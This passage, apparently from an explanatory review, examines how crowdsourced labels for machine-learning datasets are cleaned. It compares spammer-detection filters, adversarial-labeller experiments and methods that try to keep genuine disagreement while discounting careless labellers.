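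*Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (2023), which proposes a method called MaDL, tested three larger crowds on the same ten-class photographs. Every labeller labelled a random 20% of the training images. The first crowd had ten labellers, including one adversary who was right only 5% of the time. The second had 40, including eleven identical adversaries and two groups of identical specialists. The third had the original ten plus 90 copies of one random labeller.

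| Training method | 10 labellers, 1 adversary | 40 labellers, 11 identical adversaries | 100 labellers, 90 identical random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.9% | 65.2% | 14.1% |
| Crowd Layer | 83.3% | 85.0% | 57.6% |
| CoNAL | 83.8% | 86.2% | 55.5% |
| MaDL without weights | – | 87.8% | 21.7% |
| MaDL | 84.6% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| True labels | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.2% |

In the third crowd, each photograph received about 18 copies of the same random label and only two labels from anyone else. Majority vote therefore produced mostly random training labels, and the classifier's accuracy fell close to the 10% you would get by guessing.

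MaDL learns a short numerical description of how each labeller labels and gives less weight to labellers whose descriptions are similar. In a test on another dataset, the 90 copies together received about as much weight as a single specialist. The weighting made almost no difference to accuracy in the second crowd but was essential in the third, where accuracy without it was only 21.7%.

The columns don't isolate the effect of adding adversaries, because the second crowd also gained 20 copied specialists who were right about half the time. These extra labels probably explain why the error-modelling methods became more accurate even as the adversaries' share rose from 10% to 27.5%. The adversaries' own labels were of little use, because with ten classes a label known to be randomly wrong rules out only one class, so you can't recover the right answer from it as you could with two classes.

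The researchers also set aside 5% of the images, with their correct labels, to choose each method's settings and the best point in its training. A team without correct labels couldn't do this, and might not notice that its classifier had learned from the copiers.

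## Real spammers and honest people who disagree

Researchers usually test detectors on simulated bad labellers because they know exactly which labellers they added. But simulated spammers tend to behave as the detector's designers assumed, for example by choosing every label at random, so a good result may show only that the detector can find that behaviour. Tests on real spammers are rare because teams seldom keep the labels they throw out.

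Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and wrote to researchers who had reported removing spammers. Only two datasets had several answers per item and included answers from enough known spammers to be usable. In three others, the researchers had removed just one person. In another, spammers had identified themselves, but their answers no longer existed. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the preference datasets used in several of the earlier experiments, don't identify any spammers.

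The two usable datasets both cover subjects on which honest people can disagree. In DICES-350, 123 people judged whether a chatbot had said something unsafe in each of 350 conversations. The dataset's creators had classed 19 of these people (15%) as spammers. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about their working conditions. Of the 207 people who answered the 16 questions used here, 40 (19%) were known spammers.

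### Three filters on known spammers

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the labellers with three methods and removed those with the lowest scores:

- MACE estimates the probability that a labeller is trying rather than answering from habit.
- CrowdTruth multiplies a labeller's agreement with other individuals by their agreement with the crowd's combined answers. Disagreement counts for less on items that divide the crowd.
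- Average Cohen's kappa measures a labeller's agreement with each other person, corrected for chance, and takes the mean. For each pair, kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of the DICES labellers correctly, because 104 of the 123 weren't spammers. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing anyone else subtracts one, so a filter improves on that accuracy only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

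On the survey, no method beat removing no one at any cut-off, and at least half of the people each method removed were not known spammers. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat removing no one when they removed fewer than 10% of labellers, and were most accurate at 2% to 4%. That is only two to five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers stayed in the data even at the best setting. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing no one.

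The filters failed mainly because most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's. Their answers were about as varied, and their MACE and CrowdTruth scores were in the normal range. The few who stood out, mostly in DICES, gave answers that were unusually repetitive rather than random.

That last finding partly reflects how the spammers were identified. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, give two examples of reasons for excluding someone: spending suspiciously little time on the task, and giving every conversation the same label. Anyone excluded for the second reason necessarily gave fixed answers, while someone who clicked at random but took their time might have escaped notice. This objection applies less to the finding that many spammers' labels look ordinary, because something other than an obvious pattern in their labels must have given those people away. However,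 some of them may have been honest people who worked fast.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested the filters on simulated spammers. When the spammers answered at random, all three filters did clearly better than no filtering. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, only MACE succeeded, and only on DICES, where it classified everyone correctly. It failed on the survey because the same answer was the most common one for most questions, so a spammer who always gave it appeared to be right nearly every time. Much of the evidence for detectors comes from tests with random labellers, so it probably overstates how well detectors work on real crowds, at least on questions of opinion.

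Filtering also changed the average labels. Fleisig and colleagues compared each item's average label after filtering with its average among all the non-spammers. On the survey, the two stayed close until a filter had removed about 5% of people, then diverged. On DICES, CrowdTruth moved the average fastest. It also reduced the variety of answers to each item the most. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of these two crowds, but leaving most of them in did less damage than removing the people these methods mistook for spammers. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that it is best to remove fewer than 5% of labellers.

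### How a constant labeller outscores an honest dissenter

Suppose a crowd judges 100 conversations, and all but three people call the same 20 unsafe and the other 80 safe. One of the three answers "safe" every time without reading. Another is honest but stricter, and calls the same 20 conversations and 30 more unsafe. The third is honest but worries about different things, and calls 20 conversations unsafe, only two of which are among the crowd's 20.

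The table compares each of them with the rest of the crowd. The CrowdTruth figures leave out the method's weights for divisive items, and the MACE figures are calculated as if the crowd's answers were correct.

| Labeller | Agreement | CrowdTruth | Kappa | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 80% | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, stricter | 70% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Honest, different concerns | 64% | 0.41 | −0.13 | 0 |

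Raw agreement and CrowdTruth rank the spammer, who read nothing, above both honest labellers. Kappa and MACE rank the stricter labeller above the spammer, because the stricter labeller's answers still follow the crowd's to some extent. The labeller with different concerns agrees with the crowd slightly less often than chance would predict, so kappa ranks this person below the spammer and MACE gives both of them a score of zero.

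These scores don't depend on whether the dissenter is right. They would be the same if the crowd had missed a slur that only this person recognised.

### The 18.6% result

A filter can look for labellers who seem inconsistent with themselves, rather than comparing labellers with one another. In *Position* (April 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues reported that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

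They used ratings from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 chatbot prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of that person's ratings in random groups of the same size.

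The value is near 0 when a person rates all the prompts in a theme alike, and near 1 when their ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

The more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. To see how this would affect a typical small crowd, the researchers repeatedly drew five labellers per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

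The headline figure appears to be the sum of these, since 28 of 150 is almost exactly 18.6%. If so, removing inconsistent people would have changed about 11% of verdicts, not 18.6%. The paper also describes the 13-point gap between the two halves as the shift that filtering causes. The average for the whole crowd lies midway between the halves, so removing one half would move it by only about 6.6 points. These are still large effects for a step that many teams treat as routine cleaning.

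The filter may have removed noise, since some of the ratings are hard to explain as considered opinions. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In PRISM, a separate collection of ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If the less consistent labellers had no settled view, counting their answers as votes for leniency would make prompts look safer than people think they are.

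Alternatively, the filter may have removed people who shared an opinion. Inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with a person's average harm rating, so a filter that removes inconsistent people mostly removes lenient ones. Li, Mire and colleagues had chosen borderline prompts on which people were likely to disagree. They found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But these and similar traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. Most of the variation must therefore come from the prompts, from individual differences that the traits don't capture, or from noise.

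The measure of inconsistency is open to question because the prompts within one theme were written to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods is drawing a sensible distinction, but looks less consistent than someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90. A high inconsistency score may therefore mean that a person pays attention to what a prompt asks for instead of just its topic.

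The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right, and both may be partly true. Ghafouri and colleagues found that labellers fell along a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad ones, and that personal traits did little to predict where someone fell in it. They leave open whether filtering on this measure would improve a reward model, but their results show that the choice of filter can determine whether a prompt counts as harmful.

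### Is there a single true label?

Dawid–Skene, MACE and most of their successors assume that each item has one correct label and that disagreement comes from error. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption for subjective tasks. After reviewing 346 papers on labelling published between 2020 and 2025, they argue that treating labellers as "noisy sensors" mistakes differences in experience and values for errors. In their view, agreement scores make this worse because teams can raise them by removing dissenters.

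In one study, changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. Some workers also reportedly suppress their own views and guess what the client wants, for fear of not being paid. If this is common, a filter based on agreement distorts labels before anyone applies it, because workers learn to give the answer they expect from others.

The critique is much stronger for questions such as whether a joke is offensive than for medical diagnoses. Munir and colleagues themselves assume there are right answers when they report that people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than ordinary crowd workers did. And even if a different jury changes 14% of decisions, the other 86% stay the same. Munir and colleagues' review interprets other people's research, so it doesn't measure how often a filter removes a legitimate opinion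 and how often it removes a mistake.

Keeping every label isn't satisfactory either, because it gives spammers' labels the same weight as everyone else's. Two recent proposals try to keep real disagreement while discounting careless labels.

### One true label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes only one assumption of MACE, by letting each item have a different correct label for each group of labellers, such as older and younger people. Someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group can therefore score well.

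The researchers simulated 150 labellers, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often labellers answered at random. NUTMEG's estimates of each labeller's reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's labels, whereas the older methods recovered fewer as the groups disagreed more.

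Recovering the labels of a small minority takes many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of the crowd, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of its labels. When it made up 10%, even 15 per item were not enough to match that. At 15 labels per item, about a fifth of the items would get no label from a minority that small.

Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real data to predict how each demographic group would label texts for politeness and offensiveness. On politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than majority vote, MACE or the raw labels. On offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. This experiment tests whether the groups are useful, but hardly tests spam detection. The data came from POPQUORN, one of the datasets that Fleisig and colleagues had rejected because its creators had removed only one person.

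NUTMEG also needs data on which group each labeller belongs to. In the Mechanical Turk survey, workers reported frequently lying on demographic questions. Ivey and colleagues suggest inferring groups from patterns in the labels instead, but they didn't test this, and colluders could exploit it. People who all submit the same false answers would form a group, and the model would treat those answers as the group's honest opinion.

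The model also allows no disagreement within a group. A young person who sides with the older group on most items still looks unreliable.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow an approach from survey research, where people have long studied why answers differ. They distinguish four sources of disagreement:

- The item is difficult or ambiguous for everyone.
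- A labeller has a lasting tendency, such as being strict or poorly informed.
- A labeller is tired or distracted at that moment.
- A labeller understands the item differently from other people and would stand by that interpretation.

Only the last of these gives a reason to think that an item has more than one correct label. Separating them requires more than one round of labels. Chew and colleagues used a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four people had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and had explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

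The typical label had about a 90% chance of being accepted. The next table shows how far that chance falls when one source of variation is one standard deviation worse than average.

| Source of variation | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| A stricter judge | 76% |
| A more difficult item | 78% |
| A judge and labeller who see things less alike | 86% |
| A less convincing labeller | 89% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, because judges differed consistently and some pairs of people accepted each other's reasoning more readily than others did. Their results support this only weakly. By their own rule, individual truths should make the differences between labellers and between pairs much larger than the differences between items, but both were smaller. Only the judges' strictness varied more than the items did, and people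 can differ in strictness even when they agree about what is true.

The pairs also seem to include people judging their own work, since four judges and four labellers make 16 pairs only if each person is also paired with themselves. If people accept their own explanations more readily, that alone would produce some of the variation between pairs. Chew and colleagues point out that shared training or a shared shortcut could do the same, and they call the pattern evidence, but not proof, of multiple truths.

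The method is more useful as a check before filtering. If most disagreement comes from the items, rewriting the ambiguous ones will help more than removing people. If it comes from a few labellers who later reject their own answers, those labellers are probably careless. If people stand by answers that others reject, removing those people would also remove their opinion from the data. But few teams have the resources to get every label explained and then judged again months later, and four people are too few to show how well the method would work in a crowd.

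### Evidence from outside the labels

Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining labels with other information, such as how long labellers took, how often earlier clients accepted their work and whether they passed questions with known answers. This helps because an honest dissenter has no particular reason to be fast or to fail an easy question.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 labellers are spammers and the rest are honest. An agreement filter that flags half of the spammers and 10% of the honest people will flag 75 spammers and 85 honest people, so most of the people flagged are honest. Now suppose that 60% of spammers and 5% of honest people work suspiciously fast, and that speed is unrelated to agreement within each group. If you remove only people who fail both tests, you remove 45 spammers and about four honest people. More than nine in ten of the people removed are spammers, but 105 spammers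 remain.

Speed is a less reliable signal than this example suggests. Workers surveyed by Huang, Fleisig and Klein considered minimum response times biased and largely ineffective. An experienced worker can be fast and careful, and a spammer can wait before clicking.

Passing attention checks doesn't show that someone has a stable opinion. Li, Mire and colleagues' data excluded people who had failed such checks, yet some of those who remained gave ratings 100 points apart to nearly identical prompts.

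Repeating items directly tests whether a person's answers are stable. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed this for preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They say that judging one person takes 15 to 20 repeats. At a rate of 5%, that person would have to label 300 to 400 items, far more than many crowd workers do.

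Outside evidence also makes an accusation easier to answer. The surveyed workers were frustrated when clients rejected their work without explanation. Workers who are told that they answered 350 questions in ten minutes, or missed three easy ones, can dispute the record or explain it, but if they are told only that they disagreed with other people, they have no way to show that their answers were sincere.
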